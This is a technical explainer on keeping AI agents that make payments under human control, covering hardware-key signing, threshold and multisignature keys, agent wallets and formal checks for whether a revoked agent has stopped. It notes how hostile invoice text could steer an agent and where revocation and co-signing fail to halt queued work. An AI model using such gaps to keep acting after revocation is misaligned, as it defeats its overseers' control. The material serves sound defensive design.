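The device still mixes login data into whatever it signs, so only software written for these login standards can verify the result. In July 2026, Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, released firmware 5.8 with a preview of a more general method, an extension called previewSign (Yubico, 2026). It signs exactly the bytes it receives, according to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*.

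With such an extension, the payment software would write out the payee, account number and amount in a fixed format, hash the result, and send the hash to the YubiKey. The YubiKey signs the hash when the finance manager touches it. The bank computes the hash again from the payment instruction it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed one digit of the account number since the manager touched the device, the hashes differ and the bank refuses the payment.

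Changes made before the touch are harder to catch. A YubiKey has no screen, and the finance manager couldn't interpret a hash anyway, so she depends on the program that showed her the payment, which in Thales's design is the application. Malware in the application could display a payment to a regular supplier while requesting a signature for a different payment, much as attackers did in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

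Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard that firmware 5.8 supports, has the browser show the payee and amount in its own window. A dishonest web page can't alter that window, although malware in the browser could. Some cryptocurrency devices have their own screens, so the user doesn't have to rely on the browser, but still has to read a long account number on a very small display.

Under the CTAP 2.3 standard, a user's interaction with the device establishes presence, and may count as consent if the user also sees a particular prompt (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The article that the alliance reposted goes further, and says a touch proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action". The standard is more accurate, because a touch shows that somebody was at the device but can't show that they read the prompt, recognised the supplier or noticed an extra zero. The approval fatigue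 that NIST's staff describe makes each of these less likely as the number of requests increases.

Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* recommends requiring a PIN or fingerprint for signing keys. This gives better evidence of who touched the device, but not of whether that person understood the request.

### How many touches a day

Yubico lists DPoP, which signs a statement for every request, as one use of previewSign. But previewSign requires a touch for each signature, so the invoice agent's 300 calls a day would require 300 touches, more than a finance manager is likely to tolerate for long.

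She could instead touch the device once each morning to sign an eight-hour certificate for a key in the agent's server. The server's chip would then sign routine requests, and each payment above €5,000 would need another touch. This reduces 300 touches to perhaps five or six, but revocation can take longer. If she decides at ten o'clock that the agent must stop, a certificate signed at nine remains valid until five, unless the services also check a list of cancelled certificates.

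IBM, Yubico and Auth0, a login provider, proposed a similar division in March 2026. In their design, described in IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026), IBM's agents run the workflow and carry out routine tasks alone. For a high-risk action, such as a large payment or a change to production code, Auth0 sends an approval request through a separate channel, and the approver confirms it with a YubiKey. Yubico says the resulting proof is tied to a verified person and can't be intercepted or replayed.

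The strength of that proof depends on what the YubiKey signs. If it signs the payment details, the bank can check that the executed payment matches the approved one. If it only logs the approver in, the record shows that she was there and approved something, but the firm has to trust the workflow software to show what she approved.

At a hackathon for firmware 5.8, several teams used previewSign to require a tap on a hardware key before an agent's high-risk operations, instead of giving the agent what Yubico's *Code and connections* calls "blank-check API keys". The agent can't avoid the tap if the service that performs the operation verifies the signature, but an attacker who controls the agent's software can skip a check that runs only there.

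Yubico warns developers not to use previewSign in production because the extension and its algorithm will change. No stable browser supported it in September 2026 (Delitz, 2026, *Passkey Signing*), so developers had to build on Yubico's own software. The YubiKey FIPS Series, for customers who need cryptography validated to a US government standard, stays on the older firmware 5.7.4.

### Taking the key out of use

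Withholding the touch revokes a touch-based key immediately and needs no cooperation from any service, but it stops only the actions that require a touch. In the IBM design, the agent would continue its routine tasks. Payments that the finance manager had already signed would also go ahead, as they do after a token is revoked.

A firm can also disable the device. Disconnecting an HSM stops new signatures from every key inside it, while disabling a single key leaves the other programs unaffected. Someone holding a YubiKey can reset it, which erases its passkeys. A YubiKey can now report to the computer that a reset requires a long touch, which makes accidental erasure less likely. The blog self issued, written by one of CTAP's editors, lists this addition among the changes in CTAP 2.3.

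Nobody can disable a lost YubiKey remotely, because it has no network connection of its own. The device creates a separate key pair for each service, so the owner has to remove the public key from each one individually. If the finance manager registered her YubiKey with 20 services and each removal takes three minutes, she needs an hour to remove them all, and the revocation delay lasts until she finishes. The lost YubiKey keeps working at any service she forgets.

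An identity provider checks a person's login and confirms her identity to other services, so she registers her security key in one place and a lost key needs only one removal. Suppose a firm has 200 staff with security keys and 5% of them lose one each year. If keys are registered directly at 20 services, the ten lost keys lead to 200 removals and 200 new registrations, compared with ten of each under an identity provider. However, sessions and tokens that the services have already issued may remain valid after the key is removed, and when the identity provider is down, nobody can log in to any of the 20 services.

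According to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, the new firmware lets software get a lasting read-only permission to list the passkeys on a device without asking for the PIN each time. A firm could use this to record where each key works before anyone loses it. The firmware also lets up to 16 services, rather than two, identify a company's individual devices, which makes it easier to match a lost YubiKey to the right account.

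previewSign makes the bookkeeping harder. A single YubiKey credential can produce any number of public keys, and a service cannot tell that two of them came from the same device. This protects privacy, since two companies can't compare keys to track a customer. But if a firm uses a different public key with each of its banks, the banks can't work out which keys belong to a lost device. The firm needs its own list.

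### Setup, spare keys and lockout

Most studies of security keys involve people logging in to ordinary accounts. In *A Tale of Two Studies*, Reynolds, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked 31 people to set up a YubiKey for a Windows, a Google and a Facebook account. Some locked themselves out of Windows, and others wrongly believed they had turned on the protection. In the other study, 25 people used a YubiKey in daily life for four weeks and generally liked it.

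Setup screens have changed a great deal since 2018, so the failures are now mostly of historical interest. But the contrast between the two studies still suggests that setting up a key is harder than touching it each day. A firm can have an experienced person register the keys and test a login with each one before turning off the old password.

People worry about losing security keys even when setup goes well. *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?* (Lyastani, Schilling and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups in a laboratory, 94 people in all, one logging in with a security key and no password and the other with a password. People who tried the key were generally willing to give up passwords for it, but were concerned about losing it. The trial was short, so it measured first impressions and could not show how often people lose keys.

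In a more recent but less precise survey, the FIDO Alliance and the login company Imprivata asked 700 IT and security leaders in 2026 about authentication problems among frontline staff. They reported delayed patient care and widespread security workarounds. The survey covered authentication in general, and both organizations promote new login methods. Still, workarounds are a danger with hardware keys. If an agent needs someone to touch the key every few minutes, a user may leave the YubiKey plugged in and ask whoever is nearest to press it.

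The usual protection against lockout is a spare key, registered in advance and stored elsewhere. If each key has a 5% chance of going missing in a year and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. The chance is higher if both keys are kept in the same bag, because they can be lost together. The spare also doubles the number of registrations, from 20 to 40 in the earlier example, and anyone who can get to it may be able to approve payments. When the finance manager leaves the firm, somebody has to remember to remove both keys.

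### When recovery is weaker than the key

People who lose every key need another way in, and attackers can use it too. *"We've Disabled MFA for You"* (Amft, Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 2023) covers the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer a second login factor. The researchers also created accounts on 71 of the sites and tried to recover them without that factor. On many sites, access to the account's email address was enough to bypass or disable the second factor, so an account there with a hardware key is only about as safe as its owner's mailbox.

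This is a particular problem for the wholesale firm because its agent reads the accounts mailbox. If the bank sends recovery links to that address, hostile text in an invoice might lead the agent to open one. The firm should have the links sent to an address the agent can't read and require a second person to approve any new key.

An attacker who gets through account recovery can also register a new device. One security blogger's headline on the FIDO Alliance's news page reads "Attackers Can't Steal Passkeys, So They're Enrolling Their Own". An attacker's key on the finance manager's account would still work after her lost key is removed, so whoever handles the loss has to check every key registered to the account.

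Synced passkeys make recovery easier because a new phone can restore them from copies in a cloud account. The copies also weaken custody, since anyone who takes over the account may get the keys. According to the FIDO Alliance, synced passkeys can reach the second of three levels of login assurance in the US government's NIST guidance, while device-bound passkeys, which stay on one device, can reach the third. The second level is surely enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, but two device-bound keys kept in separate places are a better choice for the firm's bank account.

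A bank can check the finance manager's identity papers and restore her access, but owners of cryptocurrency who hold their own keys often have nobody to ask and may lose the money for good.

### The FIDO Alliance's work on agents

Much of this would be easier if services shared a standard for how a person with a hardware key delegates authority to an agent. On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that two groups would work on such standards. The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. An existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents. The aims in FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* include keeping users' raw credentials from agents and letting users revoke an agent's access.

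The payments group started with two contributions from its members. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an open mandate sets conditions, such as a budget, before anyone has chosen the purchase. A closed mandate authorizes a specific amount for a finished order. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, links the user's identity to a cryptographic key and lets merchants and card issuers check for themselves what the user approved.

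A user who is present can stop a purchase by withholding her approval of the final order. AP2 also covers purchases made when she is absent. According to Glenbrook's *Google* post, Google released version 0.2 with this feature and gives the example of an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale. In that case, the user signs a mandate in advance. Removing her public key later prevents new mandates, but the old one still carries a valid signature. Merchants and payment companies would have to check whether she has withdrawn the mandate, or it would have to expire quickly.

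The FIDO Alliance has published its aims and several explanations, but no finished standard for agents. Its *Download Authentication Specifications* page listed none in July 2026, and the working documents the alliance later announced concern digital wallets. CTAP 2.3 is a Proposed Standard, the alliance's final stage, but it covers communication with security keys and does not define how to delegate authority to an agent. *Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP)*, edited by Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026), is the May 2026 working draft of its successor, version 2.3.1.

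Alliance members promise everyone free use of their relevant patents only when a specification becomes a Proposed Standard. A company that builds on an earlier draft doesn't yet have that promise, and may have to rewrite its software when the draft changes.

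## Threshold signatures

Threshold signatures divide a private key among several holders, whereas a hardware key keeps all of it in one device, which its owner can lose. For example, a firm could divide a key among its invoice agent's server, its finance department and a reserve holder, so that any two of them can sign. Someone who copies the agent's share then can't pay anyone with it alone, and the firm can still pay its suppliers if it loses one share. A holder can stop the agent by refusing to sign only if no other holder can sign in its place.

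### Splitting a key

A key can be split between holders because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. (Real keys have more than 70 digits.) Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The key is the line's height at *x* = 0, and the shares are its heights at 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic wraps around after 10, as hours do on a clock, so 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The agent's server gets 10, the finance department gets 2 and the reserve holder gets 5.

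Any two holders can compute the key. A line rises by the same amount at each step, so *f*(0) = 2 × *f*(1) − *f*(2). For the agent and the finance department, that is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which wraps around to 7. The agent on its own knows only one point. Exactly one line passes through that point for each of the 11 possible keys, so the agent's share rules out none of them. To require three holders, the firm would use a parabola. In general, a threshold of *t* needs a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

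Shamir secret sharing works well for a backup that someone may need once, but it doesn't suit an agent that signs all day, because whoever combines the shares sees the whole key and can keep it.

### Signing without assembling the key

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how holders of key shares can sign together without moving their shares. The main part of a Schnorr signature is the number *r* + *c* × *key*, where *r* comes from a random number that the signer uses only once, and *c* is a challenge that the signer computes by hashing the message with some public values.

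Because this is a sum, each holder can work out one part of it. Suppose the challenge is 4. The agent's server picks 3 as its random number and computes 3 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 83, which wraps around to 6. The finance department picks 5 and computes 5 − 4 × 2 = −3, which wraps around to 8. The two parts add up to 14, which wraps around to 3, and neither holder has learned that the key is 7. A single signer with the whole key and a random number of 8 would have computed 8 + 4 × 7 = 36, which also wraps around to 3.

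The random numbers hide the shares. If the finance department reused its number for two payments, anyone who saw both of its partial signatures could subtract one from the other and work out the department's share. Each holder therefore has to delete its random number after signing. The real protocol gives each holder two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the message and who is taking part, which prevents a forgery attack on earlier schemes.

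FROST takes two rounds of communication. In the first, a coordinator, which needs no key share, collects from each holder a public commitment to the random numbers that holder will use in signing. In the second, it sends out the message to be signed, adds up the partial signatures, and checks the total against the group's public key. The result passes the same check as a signature from a single key, so the bank need not know that the firm has split its key.

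The specification, RFC 9591, is informational and not an internet standard. It lets users choose how to create the key shares. A trusted dealer can make them, but the dealer sees the whole key. With distributed key generation, the holders make their shares together, and the whole key never exists anywhere.

Ethereum and many other systems use a different kind of signature, ECDSA, which is harder to split because its formula multiplies the key by a second secret. The holders can't compute that product by adding up their parts. According to the cryptography company HashCloak, the CGGMP protocol solves this by having the holders exchange encrypted values and prove to one another that they have followed the steps, without revealing their shares.

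Makriyannis (2020) notes in *UC Non-Interactive, Proactive, Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Aborts* that only the last round of CGGMP requires the message. Holders can therefore do the slow work before a payment comes up, then send one short contribution each. A co-signer can still refuse at that stage by withholding its contribution, which the agent needs to complete the signature. The original protocol required every holder to sign, but *CGGMP21 In Rust At Last*, by the wallet company Dfns, describes a version that works with any threshold.

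### Multisignature accounts

A multisignature account also requires several signers to approve a payment, but each has a separate, complete key. The account lists their public keys and counts the valid signatures. To remove the agent, the other signers take its public key off the list, and every copy of the agent's key becomes useless for that account.

With a threshold signature, the bank knows only one public key, so it has no individual holder's key to remove. The signature works with any service that accepts ordinary signatures, while a multisignature account needs a service built to count several. It also keeps the firm's internal arrangements private. But an ordinary threshold signature doesn't show which holders made it, so after a bad payment the firm would need its own logs to find out. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, constructs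 schemes in which each signature identifies its signers.

### Revoking by refusing to co-sign

Splitting a key to make it revocable long predates AI agents that handle payments. *A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities* (Boneh, Ding and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of Alice, an employee whose company has just fired her. At the time, people who received her signed messages had to check a published list of revoked certificates. They might download it only once a week or once a month, so her signature could keep working for weeks.

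Mediated RSA gives Alice half of her private key and gives the other half to an online server, the mediator. An RSA signature raises a number derived from the message to a secret power. If that power is 7, Alice could compute the fourth power and the mediator the third, and multiplying the two results gives the seventh. Alice needs the mediator's part each time she signs, so an administrator can revoke her key by adding her name to the mediator's list of revoked users. From then on, neither Alice nor anyone who stole her half can produce a new valid signature.

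The people who check Alice's signatures don't have to do anything when her ability to sign is revoked. For the invoice agent, this solves a problem that OAuth leaves open, because the firm can run the mediator itself and stop new signatures at every bank without waiting for the banks to act. Signatures Alice made before the revocation stay valid, which suits contracts but is less desirable for payments an agent has already signed.

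When Boneh and colleagues built the system and tested it on the computers of the day, signing with a 2048-bit key took about 178 milliseconds, compared with 43 milliseconds for ordinary RSA on the same machine. The network trip accounted for only 5.5 milliseconds. Most of the difference came from splitting the key, because neither side knew its factors, which ordinary RSA uses to sign faster.

An attacker who takes over the mediator can restore revoked users but can't sign for anyone without the other half of their key. This is the mediator's main advantage over a credential broker that holds complete keys. The broker can refuse the agent's next request just as quickly, but an attacker who breaks into it can sign without the agent.

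Boneh and colleagues intended the mediator for medium-sized organizations rather than the whole internet. The mediator checks only whether it has revoked the user. It receives a hash of the message, so it can't tell a €50 payment from a €50,000 one. Co-signers for agents usually have to do more, because the firm may want to stop one payment and let the next one through. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a policy service that acts as a required co-signer and withholds its part of the signature when a transaction breaks a spending limit or goes to an unapproved address.

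### The arithmetic of loss and theft

Requiring more holders to sign makes theft harder but can make owners more likely to lock themselves out. Suppose that over a year each share has a 5% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft, and that these events are independent.

With a 2-of-2 key, losing either share locks the owner out. The chance of keeping both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the chance of a lockout is 9.75%. A thief needs both shares, and the chance of stealing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. With a 2-of-3 key, the owner is locked out only after losing at least two shares. The chance of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance of losing all three is 0.05³, for a total of about 0.73%. The same calculation for theft gives a chance of about 0.12%.

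| Arrangement | Chance of lockout | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 2% |
| One key and a complete spare copy | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| 2-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

A 2-of-3 key carries less risk of both theft and lockout than a single key. Among the arrangements with up to three holders, a 2-of-2 key protects best against theft, but it nearly doubles the chance of a lockout.

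*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) treats the best threshold as the one that minimizes the combined expected loss from theft and lockout. On the figures here, 2-of-2 has a lower expected loss than 2-of-3 only if a theft would cost more than about 115 times as much as a lockout. This might be true of a bank account that the finance manager can recover with her passport. For cryptocurrency that nobody can recover, a lockout costs as much as a theft, so 2-of-3 is far better.

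The threshold can also change over time. In most cases analyzed in the same paper, owners do best to start with a high threshold and lower it later, so that an owner who has lost shares can eventually regain access. If the attacker's chances grow much faster than the owner's chances shrink, the threshold should rise instead.

The 5% and 2% are illustrative. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023), which presents an algorithm for choosing combinations of credentials, says there are no known public statistics on how often people lose or leak them. It also shows that the best combination may treat credentials unequally. When some are easy to lose but never leak, the best design accepts any one of those alone, or a majority of the others.

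The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If the firm keeps two of its three shares with one cloud provider, and there is a 1% chance that a break-in there exposes both, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The same malware can compromise two phones of the same model, and two servers can share an administrator's password. These shared weaknesses can easily matter more than the choice between 2-of-3 and 3-of-5.

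Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, divided control of its funds among several servers using multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signing. But the servers all ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*. In practice, Multichain therefore had a single key, and when Chinese police detained the chief executive in 2023, the people who normally signed lost access. Unauthorized withdrawals shortly before Multichain announced that it was ceasing operations totaled more than $130 million, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*.

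### Two wallets for agents

Companies have started to sell split keys for AI agents, mostly for cryptocurrency. *Guardian* describes a 2-of-3 wallet in which the agent, a policy service and a human each hold one share. Normally the agent proposes a payment, and the policy service checks it against the human's rules before adding its part of the signature. AgentaOS, the product that followed, also lets the human sign manually with the policy service, or with the agent if the service is down or they want to bypass it.

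Cobo, a company that stores cryptocurrency for clients, uses separate 2-of-2 groups. Cobo's *MPC model* describes one group of the agent's machine and Cobo, and another of the human's phone and Cobo. The phone's group exists only after the human pairs the phone with the wallet, so no human holds a share until then.

| Wallet | Who signs together | What they can do | Who can't stop them by refusing |
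|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Agent and policy service | Make routine payments within the rules | Human |
| Guardian | Policy service and human | Make payments manually | Agent |
| Guardian | Agent and human | Make payments when the service is down or bypassed | Policy service |
| Cobo | Agent and Cobo | Make payments that the agent starts | Human |
| Cobo | Phone and Cobo | Make payments that the human starts | Agent |
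| Cobo | Agent and phone | Nothing, since they share no group | No one needs to |

Neither design lets the human stop the agent just by refusing to sign. In a 2-of-3 split, the other two holders can sign without her, so stopping all payments takes two refusals. A single holder has a veto only if every holder must sign. Under either design, a finance manager who keeps her share locked in a drawer would be wrong to believe that the agent can't act without her.

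The owner can stop a Guardian agent in other ways. She can pause signing with an AgentaOS command, tighten the policy service's rules, or use her share with the service's to move the money elsewhere. All three depend on the policy service working honestly. Someone who controls both the service and the agent can empty the account, and the owner can't move the money first because her share can't sign on its own.

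In Cobo's design, the company belongs to both signing groups, so it can block payments by either the agent or the human. The human can stop the agent by going to Cobo, but an outage at Cobo also stops payments from her phone. Cobo describes its split as "a mathematical guarantee, not a software promise". That description fits the claim that Cobo can't move funds with its share alone, but not the claim that it can't bypass the client's rules, because Cobo's own software applies those rules before Cobo signs.

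If the finance manager wants a veto, she and the agent can each hold half of a 2-of-2 key, but she would then have to be available for every payment. She could instead run the policy service herself as the required co-signer, have it approve routine payments automatically, and switch it off when the agent misbehaves. Cobo's *TSS Node overview* describes a similar setup in which clients connect their own servers to approve or reject each signature, and a single rejection blocks the signature.

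The agent's share still needs protection. AgentaOS's setup instructions put the agent's signing secret in a configuration file, much as developers do with API keys. A thief who copies it can request payments as the agent, and the policy service will approve any that fit the rules. A hardware-protected share would be harder to copy. Splitting the key also adds little security if one person runs everything on one machine. Agentokratia (2026), the company behind Guardian, advertises that customers who host the wallet themselves hold all three shares, so one break-in could expose more than one share.

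Some wallet companies rely on hardware instead. According to the same comparison, Privy combines the key shares inside a secure enclave for each use, and Coinbase dropped its split-key product in February 2026 in favour of a single key in an enclave. Agentokratia's founder wrote the comparison and warns readers to assume bias. Clients can still revoke an agent quickly if the enclave's software refuses the agent's requests, but they have to trust the hardware and the company that operates it.

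### Removing the agent's share

The holders of the other shares can stop the agent by refusing to co-sign, but only for as long as they keep refusing. When the firm retires the agent for good, it can refresh the shares so that the agent's share no longer works, without changing the public key.

In the earlier example, the finance department and the reserve holder choose a random line that passes through zero at *x* = 0, such as *g*(*x*) = 4*x*. Each adds the new line's height at their own position to their share. The finance department's 2 becomes 10, and the reserve holder's 5 becomes 17, which wraps around to 6. The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7*x*, so the key is still 7 and nothing changes for the bank. The agent gets no update, so if it combines its old share of 10 with the finance department's new share, also 10, the formula gives 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7.

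The *frost-core 3.0.0* software library refreshes shares in this way and removes any holder left out of the refresh. It can't change the threshold during a refresh, so the firm would have a 2-of-2 key, with a higher risk of lockout, until it added another holder.

Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* warns that a refresh does not cancel the old shares. The agent's old share, 10, and the finance department's old share, 2, still give 7. The removal works only if the finance department and the reserve holder both delete their old shares, because either one would complete the key when combined with the agent's. With a threshold of *t*, the firm can tolerate at most *t* − 2 surviving old shares besides the agent's, which means none for a 2-of-3 key and one for a 3-of-5 key.

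Nobody can prove that they have deleted an old share. The finance department may delete its share in good faith but forget that last month's server backup still contains it. An attacker who controls the reserve holder's computer during a refresh can also copy the old share before anyone deletes it. Removing a holder therefore brings back the problem of tracking every copy of a secret, which splitting the key was meant to avoid.

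The holders also have to agree that the refresh happened. In the discussion under nickfarrow's post *Modifying FROST Signers and Threshold*, one developer explains that if some holders believe the refresh succeeded and delete their old shares while others don't, the group may be unable to sign. Another asks what happens to holders who are offline and miss the update. In 2023, a reader pointed out that the post's method for removing a signer would have changed the key, and nickfarrow agreed. Blockchain Commons advises treating share refresh as experimental until experts have fully reviewed its security.

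The firm can avoid these difficulties by creating a new key and asking the bank to reject the old one. This makes every old share useless, including those in forgotten backups. But every service that accepts the old key must cooperate, and an owner of cryptocurrency may have to move the funds to a new account. Since a thief with one share can't yet sign, the firm has time to do this properly. It should first refuse the agent's requests, then replace the key if it has any doubt about who kept old shares.

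### Limits in everyday use

Signing requires enough holders to be online at the same moment. *Guardian* reports a median signing time of 1.1 seconds, plus less than two milliseconds for the policy check. Generating a key took one second when some of the calculations were done beforehand. All the parts ran on one computer, so these figures exclude network delays. At that speed, signing a hundred payments a day would add an easily tolerable delay of less than two minutes in total.

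Guardian's 2-of-3 wallet has no backup signer when the agent works at night and the human holder is asleep. It then needs both the agent and the policy service, so payments stop if either fails. In FROST, if a holder drops out partway through signing, the coordinator also has to start again with another group. The coordinator can identify a holder who sends a bad partial signature, but it can't distinguish a refusal from a crashed server. The firm should therefore have its policy service report each refusal, or staff may waste time trying to repair something that is working as intended.

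Threshold signing also doesn't work for ordinary API tokens. The accounting system must receive the token itself, so someone has to assemble the pieces before each call and then has a complete copy. The firm could use a split key where the agent proves its identity to a token issuer, provided the issuer accepts signatures. A co-signer could then block the next renewal but couldn't block the access token the agent already has. A broker is simpler for the mailbox and the ledger. Splitting the key makes more sense for the bank payments, if the bank accepts a signature as authorization.

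An automatic co-signer enforces only the rules it is given. Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to decide which messages a holder should sign, so FROST can be used to sign a fraudulent payment as readily as a genuine one. If a firm's only rule is that each payment must be below €5,000, an agent that has misread its instructions could send twenty payments of €4,900 and lose €98,000 without breaking the rule. A daily limit and a list of approved suppliers would catch that case, but they would miss one payment of €4,900 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. Human co-signers could catch it if they checked the delivery records, though they too can approve a payment when the details on their screen are wrong.

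## Formal models and software tests of stopping an agent

A co-signer can refuse the invoice agent's next payment, but it can't stop work that the agent has already handed to another service. In Zhu and Wang's example, a remote worker could still complete a reservation from a queued message after the controller had observed that the task was cancelled, the token was revoked and the local process was gone.

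Each of the controller's three observations is accurate, but none shows that all the work has stopped. In MCP and in A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, cancelling a task requests a stop but doesn't guarantee that the work has ended. Revoking the token doesn't stop a service that checked it when the job arrived and won't check it again. A local process can exit while work continues on other machines.

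As with the shared text-extraction service, the firm can't delete everything the agent started, because the remote worker may also handle orders that the purchasing manager approved separately. But if the worker keeps running, it could use the purchasing manager's approval to finish the finance manager's cancelled job.

### Closing an authorization

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to give each approval a version number, so that services can distinguish work done under a withdrawn version from work done under a current one.

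1. The firm closes the current version in its own records. Nobody can issue or delegate new access under it, and the firm fixes the list of jobs already sent from one service to another.
2. Each service that can perform an action sets up a barrier and rejects any later request that depends on the closed version.
3. Each service accounts for the work it already had. A job must have ended, lost its ability to cause further actions, or moved to another valid approval.
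4. A checker matches every job on the list with a record of what happened at the receiving end, which may have accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. The checker reports "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

A service may accept a payment after the firm closes the version but before the barrier is in place. That payment stands, and the service has to issue a receipt for it. The protocol doesn't undo anything, so a firm that wants the money back needs a separate procedure.

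The checker has to match jobs individually because two services can correctly report empty queues while a message is in transit between them. Comparing totals could also miss errors, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The checker reports "not stopped" if it finds a single live job, even when other evidence is missing. If it finds no live job but some evidence is missing, it reports "cannot tell", and waiting alone never changes that to "stopped". "Stopped" means that the closed approval can't cause any new action, though the remote worker may still be busy with purchasing orders.

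A job can move to the purchasing manager's approval only if that approval is sufficient by itself, and the move can't broaden the job. A payment that needed both managers' approval can't move once one of them withdraws.

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped" if nine assumptions hold. The hardest assumption to meet in practice is probably that the firm has listed every service and route through which the approval could lead to an action. A forgotten API key would violate it. The proof also assumes that every action passes through a service that enforces the barrier, and that the services keep honest records. The wholesale firm would need its mail provider, accounting company and bank to do both, and OAuth's revocation standard supplies only part of the evidence.

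The 17 software tests covered the following cases.

| What the test did | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The late action went through |
| Closed the authorization without a barrier | 1 | The late action went through; "not stopped" |
| Closed the authorization and set up a barrier | 2 | The service rejected the late action; "stopped" |
| Did the same, then restarted the system or used a process with outdated records | 2 | The service rejected the late action; "stopped" |
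| Moved work to another valid approval | 1 | The work continued; "stopped" for the old approval |
| Accounted for two actions accepted before the barrier | 1 | "Stopped" |
| Left a job open or a message in transit | 2 | "Not stopped" |
| Left out a barrier or a service's evidence | 2 | "Cannot tell" |
| Tried to misuse certificates, approvals or message records | 4 | The system rejected each misuse |

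The first three rows are the most informative because in each case the worker had already scheduled the same action before anyone intervened, so the barrier accounts for the difference. However, the actions were only entries in a local record. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. Since the same two people designed the protocol, the tests and the checker, all three could share a mistaken assumption about how real services behave.

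If a service reveals nothing about pending actions, the only justified answer to whether an agent has been stopped is "cannot tell". Suppose the firm's bank offers no way to list pending payments, block them or confirm what became of them. When the firm revokes the agent's access on Wednesday, the bank may have dropped Thursday's payment or may be about to send it, and the firm sees the same thing either way. A rule that answers "stopped" or "not stopped" will therefore be wrong in one of those cases. Better software at the firm can't solve this, so the bank has to provide more information or guarantee that pending payments expire by a certain time.

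### Which agents should lose access

Deciding whose work may continue gets harder as agents delegate to one another. Under the rule in *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), when someone withdraws a single delegation, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations still connects it to a trusted starting point.

Suppose the finance and purchasing departments both delegate to an agent that checks suppliers, which in turn delegates to an agent that looks up bank details. To find out which agents lose access when finance withdraws its delegation, the firm lists the agents that a chain of delegations reaches before and after the withdrawal. The agents to cut off are those on only the first list, or reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}), where *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the one withdrawn. Here neither agent loses access, because both still have a chain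 through purchasing. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop both unnecessarily.

A system can also stop too few agents. If finance's delegation were the only one and the lookup agent belonged to another company, a revocation confined to the firm's own systems would stop the supplier checker but leave the lookup agent running.

The researchers compared these approaches on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, withdrawing 1,960 delegations one at a time. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. It stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases that were selected because that agent had another valid chain. Limiting the cutoff to one organization gave the right answer in 49% of cases, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed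 an organizational boundary. VERA was right in every case, but this is weak evidence in its favor because its formula defines the right answer.

The percentages depend on workflows that the researchers wrote themselves. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications, and 31 had a step that two or more other steps lead to. This kind of sharing seems common, although a link between two steps doesn't always carry separate authority.

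An administrator dealing with a security incident is quite likely to withdraw several delegations together, and the system should remove them all before it works out which agents have lost access. For example, if finance and purchasing both withdraw, the supplier checker should stop. But a system that assesses each withdrawal against the original network finds the other chain intact both times and revokes nobody. *VERA* reports that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups of withdrawals sampled in random networks. For 2,000 agents, working out who had lost access took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures behind that calculation took about half a second.

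VERA's rule applies when either department's approval is enough, so an agent that needs both would require a different rule. VERA also doesn't cover queued jobs. The supplier checker may rightly keep running for purchasing while a job from finance is still in its queue, and that job needs the explicit accounting that Zhu and Wang propose.

### When a revocation is complete

VERA also does not specify how the decision reaches the systems that must enforce it. Liu and colleagues studied this in the gateway experiment described earlier, in which four gateways kept accepting calls after their receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation notice.

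A revocation can be divided into six stages. The issuer records it, the sender queues a notice, the receiver acknowledges the notice, the receiver stores it, every gateway starts refusing calls, and no further actions take effect during a set period. Evidence from the first four stages can't show that the revocation is complete, because two runs can look identical until the notice is stored, after which the gateways receive the update in one run and lose their connection in the other. A firm faces the same uncertainty when its bank doesn't reply, but gateways can resolve it by sending receipts.

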